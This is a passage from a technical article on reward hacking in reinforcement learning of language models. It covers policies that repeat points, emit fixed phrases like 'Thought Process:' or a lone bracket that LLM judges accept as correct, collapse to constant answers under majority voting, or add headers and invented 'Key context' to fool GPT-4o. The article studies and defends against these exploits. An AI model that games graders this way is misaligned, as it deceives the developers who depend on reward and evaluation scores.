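$$F_1=\frac{2\times 0.25\times 0.5}{0.25+0.5}=0.33.$$

If the policy states the matching point five more times, six of its nine points match. Precision rises to 0.67 while recall stays at 0.5, and F1 becomes 0.57. The process reward was 1 for an F1 above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, so in this example the copies alone would earn the full reward.

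Wang and colleagues responded by telling the grading model to check for repeated arguments before it compared the critiques. This addresses the cause more directly than a length penalty would, because a long critique that makes many separate, valid points keeps its reward.

### A length reward under which repetition fell

Rewarding length doesn't always produce repetition. Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, used GRPO to train mathematics models without checking a single answer. Their reward had two parts. The format part gave 1 point if the final answer was in a box and parsed as valid mathematics. The length part depended on $x$, the answer's length as a fraction of the maximum:

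$$R_{\text{length}}=\begin{cases}1-\left(1-\dfrac{x}{p}\right)^2 & \text{if } x\le p\\[2ex] 1-2\left(\dfrac{x-p}{1-p}\right)^2 & \text{if } x>p\end{cases}$$

With $p = 0.5$, the length reward peaks at 1 for an answer of half the maximum length and falls to −1 at the maximum. An answer in the wrong format can't get a positive total reward.

At the start of training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B repeated itself a lot, often by printing one answer box after another. The longest repeated substring ratio on MATH500 dropped sharply within about 15 steps and then stayed stable. Average accuracy on three benchmarks rose from 36.6% to 56.8%, compared with 53.0% for a run that rewarded correct answers. More than half of that 3.8-point lead comes from solving two more problems on AIME 2024, which has only 30, so the two runs performed about equally well.

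The length reward probably didn't cause the fall in repetition, because the ratio fell in the same way in the run that rewarded correct answers. But this length reward didn't bring the repetition back. Xin and colleagues also tried adding a reward that increased linearly with length, up to the limit, to the reward for a correct answer. By step 54, answers had grown so long that the limit cut off 52.9% of them. A length reward that peaks well below the limit removes the incentive to keep adding text.

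Training covered about 100 steps, which may have been too short for hacking to appear, since Yeo and colleagues saw it only after enough training. The average ratio can also hide loops in individual answers. Xin and colleagues print one answer in which their model solves the same equation repeatedly, introducing each attempt as a step-by-step solution. They acknowledge that such redundancy may exploit the length reward.

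### Explanations that shrink under a label reward

When the reward depends only on the label, the text around the label may get shorter. One content-moderation model's explanations shrank from about 250 words to under 50 when it was trained with a reward for correct labels.

A label reward does not depend on length, so something else must shorten the text. Under standard GRPO, a plausible cause is the division by answer length, which favours short answers among those with the right label. Long explanations also give the model more chances to reason its way to the wrong label or hit the token limit.

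Whether this counts as reward hacking depends on what the designers wanted. If they wanted only labels, and labels on new posts became more accurate, the model improved and became cheaper to run. If moderators or users were meant to read the explanations, the true reward includes the quality of those explanations, which may have fallen while the proxy reward rose.

Even then, the moderation model's shorter explanations differ from the other cases here because they look more like a side effect of an incomplete reward than an exploit. The model could presumably have earned the same reward with its long explanations intact, whereas Yeo and colleagues' model earned more reward because it repeated itself. The practical risk is the same, though, because the reward curve doesn't reveal either problem.

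Word count alone doesn't show whether the shorter explanations lost anything useful. A 40-word explanation that names the rule and the offending phrase may be more useful than 250 words of general remarks. To find out, people would need to compare short and long explanations for the same posts.

A correct label can't replace that comparison, because a model choosing between only two labels can often be right for a bad reason. Wang and colleagues checked the critiques behind correct preference labels and found flaws in 26% of them for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter reward model. When they added a reward for the critique, label accuracy on held-out data also improved, so rewarding critiques may be useful even to designers who care only about labels.

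### Format without content

A reward for format alone can do much more damage. In one run, it raised the format score from 0.438 to the maximum of 1.000, while accuracy fell by about nine tenths, from 0.228 to 0.025. This is reward hacking if the designers wanted correct answers.

An empty template passes the format check as easily as a full solution. Once every rollout passes, the rewards within each group have zero variance, so they can't steer the policy back towards solving the problem.

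Yet Xin and colleagues found that a format-only reward improved accuracy in every model they tried:

| Model | Average accuracy before | After format-only reward | After correctness reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6% | 51.6% | 53.0% |
| OctoThinker-8B (based on Llama 3.1) | 18.7% | 30.4% | 38.7% |
| Mathstral-7B | 23.6% | 27.7% | 32.9% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base | 0.3% | 13.2% | 13.1% |

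These models already had much of the ability they needed. When Xin and colleagues drew 64 answers per problem from the untrained Qwen model, at least one was correct for 94% of the MATH500 problems. Poor formatting had hidden some of this ability, because the answer checker gave no credit for results it couldn't find. The format check was fairly strict and rejected empty boxes and malformed expressions.

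Even so, the policy could have passed the check by boxing the same number every time. A likely reason it didn't is that most of its well-formatted answers were full solutions even before training, so training on format mostly reinforced genuine attempts. In one of the tests on MATH500, the untrained Qwen model passed the format check 87% of the time and was correct 62% of the time.

If many of the untrained model's answers that pass a format reward are empty or wrong, training can reinforce them as readily as good ones. It is worth checking a sample of fifty passing answers before the run to see what proportion are bad. LLM judges have a related weakness, because some accept a fixed phrase as a correct answer.

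### The 20-character summaries

The last case is not reward hacking, although it looks like it. In a tutorial exercise, a developer used GRPO to train a model to write summaries of about 20 characters, but the model ended up writing nonsense that filled the maximum length.

A natural reward for this task is minus the distance from the target. With $c$ for the number of characters,

$$r=-\,|\,20-c\,|.$$

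A 25-character summary scores −5, and 1,000 characters of nonsense score −980. Long nonsense is close to the worst possible output under such a reward, so the policy gained nothing from it. The first of the three questions for any suspected case is whether the proxy reward rose, and here it did not.

The run stayed there because its groups had zero reward variance. If all eight rollouts in a group fill the limit, they all score −980, and a policy that never stops early no longer produces a higher-scoring rollout for GRPO to reinforce.

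This also distinguishes the run from Chart-RVR, where newline filler earned the full length reward. Sinha and colleagues could fix their reward by no longer rewarding blank lines. A stricter reward would not help the summary run, because the existing one already ranks the nonsense near the bottom. The developer has to return to a checkpoint that still produces some short summaries and find out what moved the policy away from them, such as a learning rate that was too high.

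## Fixed phrases that an LLM judge accepts as correct answers

An LLM judge sometimes marks a response correct even though it contains no answer. If the judge accepts the same phrase for most questions, a policy can earn nearly full reward by writing only that phrase, which then becomes a sentinel output.

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that ended with the policy producing fixed phrases that the judge accepted as correct. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B, was trained on 30,000 questions, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. The judge saw the question, a reference answer and the policy's response, and replied YES (reward 1) or NO (reward 0).

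During the run, responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens while KL divergence rose sharply. Given 5,000 new questions, the trained policy answered 94% of them with only "Thought Process:" and another 3% with "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge accepted about 90% of these empty responses.

The algorithm was REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient method than GRPO, with normalised rewards and four responses per question. A KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 did not prevent the collapse. A policy can probably find a phrase like this easily, because many genuine solutions begin with one and the policy only has to stop early.

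### False positive rates by type of judge

Zhao and colleagues then tested ten responses without content, including punctuation marks and a blank space, on five sets of questions. None of these responses answered a question, so every YES from a judge was a false positive.

| Type of judge | Models | Average false positive rate | Highest rate for one phrase on one question set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open general-purpose models | Llama 3 8B and 70B, Qwen2.5-72B | 67–81% | 91–95% |
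| Smaller Qwen model | Qwen2.5-7B | 13% | 31% |
| Proprietary models | GPT-4o, o1, Claude 4 Sonnet | 6–15% | 37–58% |
| Models trained as verifiers | Multi-sub RM, General-Verifier, Omni-Judge | 1–14% | 12–87% |

The last column matters more for training, because a policy needs only one phrase that the judge accepts. General-Verifier had an average rate of 9.7% but accepted "Thought process:" on 87.0% of the AIME problems.

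Ordinary accuracy checks would not have revealed the problem, because Qwen2.5-72B agreed with human graders almost as well as GPT-4o did on real responses. Its Cohen's kappa was 0.88, compared with 0.90 for GPT-4o (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

### Why the reference answer did not protect the judge

The judge was instructed only to compare the response with the reference, and to reply NO if the response was unclear or incomplete. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges sometimes solve the question themselves and compare the reference with their own result. If the two match, the judge replies YES even though the policy gave no answer. They occasionally saw Claude 4 do this.

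To test the hypothesis, they removed the question from the prompt so that the judge had nothing to solve. Qwen2.5-72B's average false positive rate fell from 87.6% to 0.0% on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. On NaturalReasoning, a set of open-ended questions, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. The judge still accepted half of the empty responses there, so the hypothesis can't be the whole explanation.

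The acceptance rates on easy and hard problems are also mixed evidence that judges rely on their own solutions. A judge that does so should accept fewer empty responses when the problems are too hard for it. Qwen2.5-72B fits this pattern, accepting 87.6% on GSM8K and 54.0% on the harder AIME problems, but Llama 3 70B accepted 83.4% on GSM8K and 89.1% on AIME.

Asking the judge to reason before its verdict and taking the majority of five verdicts did not reliably help. The average rate at which Qwen2.5-72B accepted fixed phrases as correct fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, but Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 12.6% to 40.4%.

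### Training a judge on truncated answers

A list of banned phrases is easy to get around. Zhao and colleagues searched a large collection of text for sentences similar to their test phrases and found "Let's do this step by step.", which GPT-4o accepted as correct on 50% of GSM8K problems. They therefore retrained the judge, starting from an existing set of 160,000 graded responses.

1. They sampled 20,000 questions from the set.
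2. GPT-4o-mini wrote a step-by-step solution to each.
3. They kept only the first sentence, which usually restates the task without solving it.
4. They labelled these fragments NO and added them to the original 160,000 items.
5. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B on all 180,000.

The new judges had average false positive rates of 0.1% and 0.8%, and their highest rates were 2.9% and 5.4%. None of the ten test phrases appeared among the added fragments, so the judges had learned to reject more than those fragments. Their agreement with human graders was 0.90 and 0.87, so they had not become too strict.

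Multi-sub RM is the same 7-billion-parameter model trained on only the original 160,000 items, without the fragments. Its average rate was 1.1%, compared with 12.6% for the model without verifier training. Most of the average improvement therefore came from ordinary verifier training, though the prompts also differed. Adding the fragments mainly reduced the worst-case rate, from 11.5% to 2.9%.

The repaired judges could still accept other kinds of phrases. Zhao and colleagues note that their fragments cover only the openings of solutions, not the remarks about checking or reflection that often come near the end.

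### Newer judges and other prompts

All these judges date from 2025 or earlier. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) audited newer ones on 471 mathematics problems. The three models below received the same prompt, which contained the reference answer but not the question.

| Judge | Accepts a lone "{" | Accepts "Thought process:" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 69% | 86% |
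| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 84.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 1.5% |

Qwen3.8 rejected almost every fixed response, but Qwen3.6, also released in 2026, accepted a single bracket as a correct answer on most problems. A recent judge may therefore still have one of these flaws even if another has been fixed. Both are fairly small open models, so their acceptance rates are weak evidence about the largest current systems.

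The prompt may affect the false positive rate as much as the model does. Qwen2.5-7B accepted "Thought process:" on 86% of problems here, but on only 12.1% of MATH problems when Zhao and colleagues left the question out of the prompt. The comparison is rough because the problems also differed, but a developer should still measure false positives with the exact prompt and settings that training will use.

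### How GRPO spreads a rare exploit

Suppose that rewards are 0 or 1 and that the judge accepts a share $p$ of a group. The mean reward is $p$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so each accepted rollout has the advantage

$$A_{\text{accepted}}=\frac{1-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

and each rejected one has $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. One accepted rollout in eight gets an advantage of 2.65. If the judge accepts four in eight, each gets 1.00, and if it accepts seven, each gets 0.38. Some implementations use the sample standard deviation, which lowers the first figure to 2.47.

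An exploit that the judge accepts only some of the time is also penalised when it fails. If the judge accepts the phrase at a rate $F$, the average advantage of a rollout with that phrase is

$$F\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}-(1-F)\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}=\frac{F-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}.$$

This treats $p$ as fixed, which is reasonable while the phrase is rare. GRPO therefore reinforces a phrase, on average, only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's other responses to the same prompts. A phrase with a 30% false positive rate becomes more likely on prompts where the judge accepts 20% of responses and less likely where it accepts 60%.

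### Predicting which phrase the policy will exploit

A phrase that the judge accepts is harmless if the policy never writes it. Lyu and colleagues therefore combine two measurements taken before training. One is the judge's false positive rate for a pattern, and the other is the policy's propensity, the share of its responses that fit the pattern. They multiply these to get the pattern's exposure, which is easiest to read as a number per training step:

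$$\text{exposure}=\text{rollouts per step}\times\text{propensity}\times\text{false positive rate}$$

If 2.13% of responses fit a pattern and the judge accepts 61% of those responses, a step with 256 rollouts contains about 3.3 rewarded exploits on average.

Lyu and colleagues tested this with seven judges and 14 known patterns, including symbols, reasoning openers and unsupported claims that the answer is correct. Each run trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO for 300 steps, using eight rollouts for each of 32 prompts and no KL penalty. The judge's verdict was the only reward. A rule-based checker recorded whether answers were actually correct but did not affect training.

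The policy almost never produced the patterns by itself (19 of 174,760 responses), and three control runs without intervention showed no exploitation. Lyu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers after replacing some of them with the patterns. Each pattern replaced 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the answers. The team rotated these percentages across three starting policies so that no pattern was always the most common.

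A pattern counted as exploited when its share of wrong but accepted answers on evaluation problems had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive checks, ten steps apart. This happened in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the pattern with the highest exposure was exploited first. The pattern with the highest false positive rate was exploited first in 6 runs, and the pattern with the highest propensity in 2.

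False positive rates were much better at identifying which patterns were dangerous at all. In the 24 runs with the four main judges, a randomly chosen exploited pattern had a higher false positive rate than a randomly chosen unexploited one 93.7% of the time, and a higher exposure 97.4% of the time. Measuring propensity therefore helps mostly in predicting which of several dangerous patterns is exploited first.

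High accuracy on ordinary answers did not protect the judges from exploitation. One verifier with 97.9% accuracy was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems, while the model it was built from, with 93.3% accuracy, was exploited in only one. The verifier accepted "{" as correct on 63% of problems, and the original model accepted it on 13%.

### Onset and later takeovers

Exposure also predicted when exploitation would begin. For a pattern with exposure $x$, the fitted onset was at about step

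$$t\approx\frac{281}{x^{1.03}},$$

so doubling the exposure roughly halves the wait. A plausible reason is that the policy needs a certain number of rewarded examples before a pattern takes off. In the main runs, exploited patterns had collected between 234 and 804 rewards by then.

Lyu and colleagues seeded six policies with only two patterns each and recorded further predictions before training them. One pattern had the higher propensity and the other the higher false positive rate. The table shows one run from each of the three settings, with the pattern that the policy exploited first in bold.

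| Seeded patterns | Propensity | False positive rate | Exposure | Predicted onset, with 90% window | Observed onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **claim of authority** / claim of proof | 2.13% / 0.59% | 61% / 90% | 3.33 / 1.35 | 82 (44–153) | 60 |
| **"{"** / "Thought process:" | 2.46% / 0.66% | 69% / 86% | 4.33 / 1.46 | 62 (33–117) | 40 |
| **claim of proof** / fake system notice | 1.40% / 1.87% | 90% / 30% | 3.23 / 1.43 | 84 (45–158) | 60 |

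In all six runs, exposure correctly predicted which pattern would be exploited first, and exploitation began within the predicted window. But the windows are wide, and exploitation always began earlier than the central prediction, so a developer who uses the formula should start checking well before the predicted step.

One exploit can replace another during training. In the second run in the table, "Thought process:" became an exploit ten steps after "{" and had replaced it by step 300. This follows from the advantage formula: once "{" fills most of a group, $p$ approaches the 69% rate at which the judge accepts "{", so the average advantage of "{" approaches zero. The judge accepts "Thought process:" 86% of the time, so its average advantage is still about 0.37. A pattern can replace another like this only if the policy still samples it.

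Blocking one phrase did little to delay reward hacking. In two runs, Lyu and colleagues programmed the reward to reject the pattern that the policy had previously exploited. The policy exploited a different pattern instead, only 10 steps later than the original in one run and 20 in the other. In two more runs, they blocked the pattern with the highest false positive rate, and the policy still exploited the same pattern as before.

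Exposure predicted the winner in three of these four runs. In the fourth, it predicted a fake system notice, which never spread because the judge accepted it barely more often than the policy's responses overall (30% versus 26%).

### Why exploitation occurred only on hard prompts

Lyu and colleagues trained separately on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts, and easy ones, which it had solved five to seven times. Exploitation appeared in 12 of the 21 main runs on hard problems with seeded patterns, but in none of the 12 runs on easy problems, even though some patterns there had exposures as high as 9.4. In the main runs on hard problems, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 spread.

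The judges accepted the patterns equally often in both settings, so the difference came from how often the other responses in each group were accepted. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19–23% of all responses to hard problems and 61–67% of those to easy ones. An accepted exploit therefore had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems but only 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones.

The average effect differs even more when rejected exploits are included. The table applies the average-advantage formula to two patterns, with overall acceptance rates of 21% for hard problems and 64% for easy ones.

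| False positive rate | Average advantage, hard problems | Average advantage, easy problems |
|---|---|---|
| 61% | +0.98 | −0.06 |
| 90% | +1.69 | +0.54 |

On easy problems, training slightly suppresses the first pattern but still reinforces the second, so easy prompts may only delay an exploit that has a very high false positive rate. A 300-step run is too short to show whether they delay it or prevent it. The hard and easy problems also came from different mixes of sources, which might have contributed to the result.

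Leaving out the division by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does, would reduce the difference between hard and easy problems but not remove it. An accepted exploit would still have an advantage of about 0.8 on hard problems and 0.33 to 0.39 on easy ones.

The audit takes little compute compared with a failed run. Lyu and colleagues found that 4,000 sampled responses were enough to measure how often the policy produced each pattern that could win. But the audit covers only patterns someone thought to look for, and all the evidence comes from one small policy that the team had taught to produce them. Larger policies may find others, and Zhao and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter policy collapsed without being taught any.

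### One constant answer under majority voting

A policy can also collapse to a fixed answer without an LLM judge. Majority-vote training treats the most common final answer in a group as correct and gives every rollout that matches it a reward of 1. This requires no labelled answers, and it works at first because a model's most common answer is right more often than a single attempt.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way on about 17,000 competition problems. They used RLOO with 32 rollouts per group. RLOO is a relative of GRPO that compares each rollout's reward with the average of the others in its group but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

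Accuracy on held-out problems rose for the first 400 to 600 steps, to about three quarters of the final accuracy reached by training with true answers. It then collapsed, just as the majority-vote reward and the KL divergence jumped. After 1,200 steps, the model responded to every problem with incoherent text and the number 1 in an answer box. This is reward hacking, because the majority-vote reward is highest when all of the model's answers to a problem match, and always answering 1 guarantees that they do.

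The same thing can happen on a single prompt. Suppose five of eight rollouts answer 1 and the other three give the correct answer, 12. Under GRPO with a majority-vote reward, the wrong answers get an advantage of +0.77 and the correct ones −1.29. Once all eight rollouts answer 1, their rewards have zero variance and can no longer correct the error. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that a majority-vote reward drives the probability of the policy's most likely answer to 1, whether or not it is correct.

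That proof concerns one prompt at a time, so it doesn't explain why the model ended up giving the same answer to every prompt. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that a constant stream of new problems favours a shortcut that works on all of them. When they trained on only the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the model settled on one answer per problem in nearly every case, and its accuracy did not collapse.

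A constant answer has to win the vote to be rewarded, so it can't start from a single rollout, as a phrase that fools a judge can. On a hard problem, two matching rollouts may be enough. If two of eight rollouts answer 1 and the other six all differ from each other, the two win the vote and each gets an advantage of 1.73 under GRPO. This fits the finding that collapse came sooner on harder training data. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on the easiest third of the problems, the model did not collapse in three passes through them. The reward quickly settled near 0.9, which left little more to gain.

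They found two other ways to keep the gains. One was to stop training early, using a labelled validation set of 1% of the data. The other was to take the majority answers from the original model once and keep them fixed, so that a policy that always answers 1 earns a reward only where that majority answer was 1.

The collapse also occurs under GRPO. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions with majority-vote rewards. The model improved at first but collapsed after 500 steps as its responses converged on a single output. Of the models they tested, only those with extra pretraining on mathematics benefited from this reward.

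Later methods try to intervene before a wrong answer becomes the majority. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), one called TTRL-Guard detects when correct answers are disappearing from the vote. Such safeguards reduce the risk, but the reward still depends on the model's own answers, so a mistake that most of them share can still be rewarded.

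## A formatting style that a judge mistakes for correct answers

A policy that collapses to a fixed phrase is easy to notice from a few answers, but an exploit is harder to spot when every answer is long, different and on topic. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes such a case, found by accident during a comparison of reward mixtures.

Su trained four models with GRPO on each of four data mixtures, for 16 runs in total. One mixture consisted only of HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents. GPT-4o compared each answer with a reference and graded it correct, incorrect or not attempted. A correct grade earned a reward of 1, and the other two earned 0.

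Su tracked progress using 150 questions from SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up subset of the SimpleQA benchmark of short factual questions. No run trained on these questions, but GPT-4o graded the answers too.

Fifteen of the sixteen runs looked normal. The other trained Qwen3-4B on HotpotQA alone. Its judged accuracy on SimpleQA stayed near 5% for about 400 steps, then climbed to about 95% within a few hundred more. Its judged accuracy on HotpotQA rose from about 30% to about 95% over the same period.

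The SimpleQA score was implausible. *Beyond Math and Code* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B answers 2.96% of the full benchmark correctly, so 5% is a normal starting point. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) reports 34.4% for GPT-4o itself, and the best model tracked by the research organisation Epoch AI scores 94%. Training on HotpotQA could hardly have taught a 4-billion-parameter model so many obscure facts.

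### Does the answer contain the reference?

Su first used reference matching, which checks whether a response contains the reference answer or its significant words. The counts below are calculated from the percentages Su reports.

| Model and training | Judged correct | Contains reference | Both | Judged correct without reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 8 (5.3%) | 12 (8.0%) | 7 | 1 |
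| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA only | 47 (31.3%) | 10 (6.7%) | 7 | 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, mixture with 45% HotpotQA | 7 (4.7%) | 15 (10.0%) | 5 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA only | 6 (4.0%) | 6 (4.0%) | 4 | 2 |

Seven answers both passed the judge and contained the reference before training, and seven did afterwards, so the entire rise came from answers without the reference. (Among accepted answers, 7 out of 47, or 15%, contained the reference. The post's summary gives this share as 6.7%, which is actually the share of all answers.) On HotpotQA, GPT-4o accepted 50.7% of the trained model's answers, but only 16.0% contained the reference.

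The matching rule is crude and can reject a correct paraphrase or a number that is close enough. It can also accept a response that mentions the right name but gives another as its answer. Missed paraphrases are unlikely to explain 40 answers, though, because the rule rejected only one of the untrained model's answers that the judge had accepted. Longer answers are also more likely to include the right words by accident, which would make the trained model look better.

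The rule is also close to the judge's own instructions. Su used the grading prompt from *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024). The prompt accepts an answer only if it fully contains the reference and does not contradict it, with some allowance for typos and obvious omissions. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded answers and disagreed with the grader on two. Accuracy on ordinary answers did not prevent exploitation, as was also the case with the judges that accepted fixed phrases.

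### Why repeated grading cannot reveal bias

Su then had GPT-4o grade the same answers five times. The SimpleQA scores ranged from 32.0% to 34.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points, and the HotpotQA scores had a standard deviation of 1.0. Between 95% and 97% of the answers got the same grade every time.

This rules out an unlucky grading, but not a biased judge. If $a$ is the true accuracy, $b$ is the judge's bias and $e_k$ is random error in grading $k$, then

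$$\text{score}_k=a+b+e_k.$$

Averaging many gradings shrinks the random error but leaves $b$ unchanged. Suppose 5% of the answers are right, and the judge always accepts those and the same 28% of the wrong ones. Every grading then gives 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.28 = 31.6%, with no spread.

*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar problem with a QwQ-32B judge that was sensitive to formatting. The judge gave high-performing models inflated scores, even though the confidence intervals looked reasonable.

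Repeated grading helps find unclear cases. Haas and colleagues graded each response ten times and read those with the most disagreement between grades. This check would miss an answer that the judge wrongly accepts all ten times.

The small spread between gradings also doesn't include the uncertainty from using only 150 questions. For a score of 31.3%, the standard error from this sampling is about 3.8 points, four times the spread. The rise from 5.3% is still much too large to be chance.

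### Headers and invented context

Su found that 59% of this run's HotpotQA answers contained "###" Markdown headers, compared with at most 22% in any other run. A "Key context" section with made-up background appeared in 55%, compared with at most 13% in any other run. The answers were also longer, with more bold text, bullet points and labels such as "Final Answer".

Su had to infer this bias from the outputs, whereas some experimenters plant a known bias in a judge. The counts alone aren't enough to identify which feature led GPT-4o to accept wrong answers, because several features changed together.

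### The reformatting test

To isolate the effect of style, Su had GPT-4o add headers, bullets and structure to existing answers without changing what they said. The same judge then graded the new versions. Su repeated the test with a second reformatter, which the post labels "GPT-5 (o3)", although GPT-5 and o3 are different models.

| Qwen3-4B training | Benchmark | Original score | Change with GPT-4o | Change with second reformatter |
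|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | SimpleQA | 5.3% | +12.0 | +14.7 |
| Mathematics only | SimpleQA | 3.3% | +11.3 | not reported |
| Mixture | SimpleQA | 4.7% | +12.0 | +17.3 |
| HotpotQA only | SimpleQA | 31.3% | +10.0 | −1.3 |
| None | HotpotQA | 24.0% | +7.3 | +12.0 |
| Mixture | HotpotQA | 24.0% | +12.7 | +15.3 |
| HotpotQA only | HotpotQA | 50.7% | −4.0 | −5.3 |

The other models gained 7 to 17 points. Su concludes that GPT-4o favours structured answers and that the HotpotQA-only model had little to gain because its style already suited the judge. Three of that model's four results fit this explanation, but its 10-point gain on SimpleQA does not, since it is nearly as large as the other models' gains. The losses are also small, since 1.3 points is two answers out of 150.

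A more serious weakness of the test is that the reformatter may have corrected some answers. GPT-4o can answer many more SimpleQA questions correctly than Qwen3-4B can. If GPT-4o corrected about four in ten of the wrong answers to questions it could answer itself, that alone would produce a 12-point gain. The second reformatter, whether GPT-5 or o3, is more accurate still (both score about 51% on SimpleQA Verified), and its gains were larger, though better formatting could also explain that difference.

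Running the reference match on the reformatted answers would show whether the reformatting had added correct facts, but the post does not report this check. A simple program could instead strip the headers, bold text and bullets from the trained model's answers. The program cannot add facts, so if the score fell towards 5%, formatting would be the cause. A second version without the "Key context" sections would show how much those contribute.

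### From a modest bias to a takeover

If the test did measure a real preference for structure, even a modest one could be enough for GRPO. GPT-4o accepted 24.0% of the untrained model's HotpotQA answers and 31.3% after the first reformatting. Put these rates into the formula for an exploit's average advantage, and structured answers start with

$$\frac{0.313-0.24}{\sqrt{0.24\times0.76}}\approx+0.17.$$

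This push is weak but goes in the same direction on most batches, which would fit the roughly 400 steps before the jump. It can't explain why the other three models trained on HotpotQA alone stayed normal. They may have used the style too rarely for it to spread, or Qwen3-4B may have found it by chance. The post doesn't report repeating the run with another random seed.

### The gap between 95% and 31.3%

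The training curve reached about 95% on both SimpleQA and HotpotQA, but the final table gives 31.3% for SimpleQA and 50.7% for HotpotQA. Su describes the table as a cleaner snapshot from the end of training, on a fixed set of 150 questions, but does not explain the difference.

A different sample of questions could not plausibly produce such a large gap. The policy may have declined from its peak before training ended, although GRPO would normally counteract such a large drop in reward. The two evaluations may also have used different prompts or sampling settings.

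The gap matters because the matching, regrading and reformatting results all concern the final snapshot, where GPT-4o accepted 29% of the answers that lacked the reference. If true accuracy was still about 7% at the peak, the judge must have accepted more than 90% of the wrong answers there. Headers and invented context may not fully explain such a high rate.

### Larger tests of formatting bias

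Larger studies confirm that many judges favour formatting, but they also raise doubts about GPT-4o. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026; reviewed on OpenReview) gave five judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in Markdown and one in plain prose. The bias score is the share of verdicts for Markdown minus the share for plain prose, so an unbiased judge scores 0.

| Judge | Bias towards Markdown |
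|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 |

Two people who rated 30 of the pairs chose Markdown 57% of the time on average. GPT-4o, the judge Su used, chose it 53% of the time, and the other four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The 12-point gains from reformatting are more surprising because GPT-4o was the least biased of the five. However, Soumik's judges chose between two answers, while Su's compared one answer with a reference.

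GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, was much more susceptible. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) paired answers that had a given feature with copies that lacked it, using 200 pairs per feature. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the versions with bold text had a win rate of 89.5%, and those with lists had a win rate of 75.75%.

A judge may prefer one of two equally good answers without preferring a wrong answer to a right one. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges would choose the wrong answer, using 500 pairs for each type of bias. In the formatting pairs, the wrong answer had headings and equations while the right one was plain text. In the authority pairs, the wrong answer cited made-up studies or institutions.

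| Judge | Chose the right answer despite formatting | Chose the right answer despite false authority |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.6% | 78.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 71.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 91.2% | 51.0% |

This suggests that the invented "Key context" sections may have influenced Su's judge more than the headers did. The comparison is not conclusive because the formatting pairs used grade-school mathematics, which a judge can check, while the authority pairs used factual questions. Yin and colleagues found that warning the judges about false authority raised their accuracy on the authority pairs to 90.6%, 82.8% and 74.8%, so a prompt change helps but does not remove the weakness.

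### New questions, same judge

SimpleQA looked like an independent test because no run had trained on it. But if $a$ is the true accuracy and $f$ is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, the score is

$$\text{judged accuracy}=a+(1-a)f,$$

assuming that the judge accepts every right answer. New questions keep a policy from raising $a$ by memorising training answers. They do nothing about $f$ if the same judge grades them, because a style that misleads the judge on HotpotQA can do so on SimpleQA too. With reference matching as a rough guide to the truth, $a$ went from 8.0% to 6.7% in Su's run, while $f$ went from 1 in 138 to 40 in 140.

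An independent evaluation therefore needs a different grading method as well as new questions. Another LLM judge may not be enough. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that some policies also mislead judges that took no part in their training. For short factual questions, it takes little work to match answers against references or to have a person read the accepted answers, of which Su's final snapshot had only 47.

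### No recurrence with a new judge

Su later replaced the long grading prompt with a five-line instruction to check whether the answer means the same as the reference. The new judge runs at temperature 0 instead of 0.5, which makes its grading less random, and uses two grades instead of three. Su has since trained many more configurations without seeing reward hacking again.

This is encouraging but weak evidence that the new prompt solved the problem. Twelve of the original 16 runs used the HotpotQA reward, and only one of them went wrong. The post does not give the actual number of further runs, but if the risk were still one in twelve per run, 20 runs would all stay normal about 17% of the time.

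Su also uses the new judge for both training and evaluation, so an exploit that spread slowly could raise both scores without the sudden jump that revealed the first exploit. Logging the reference match alongside the judge's score at every evaluation would expose a slow exploit like this.

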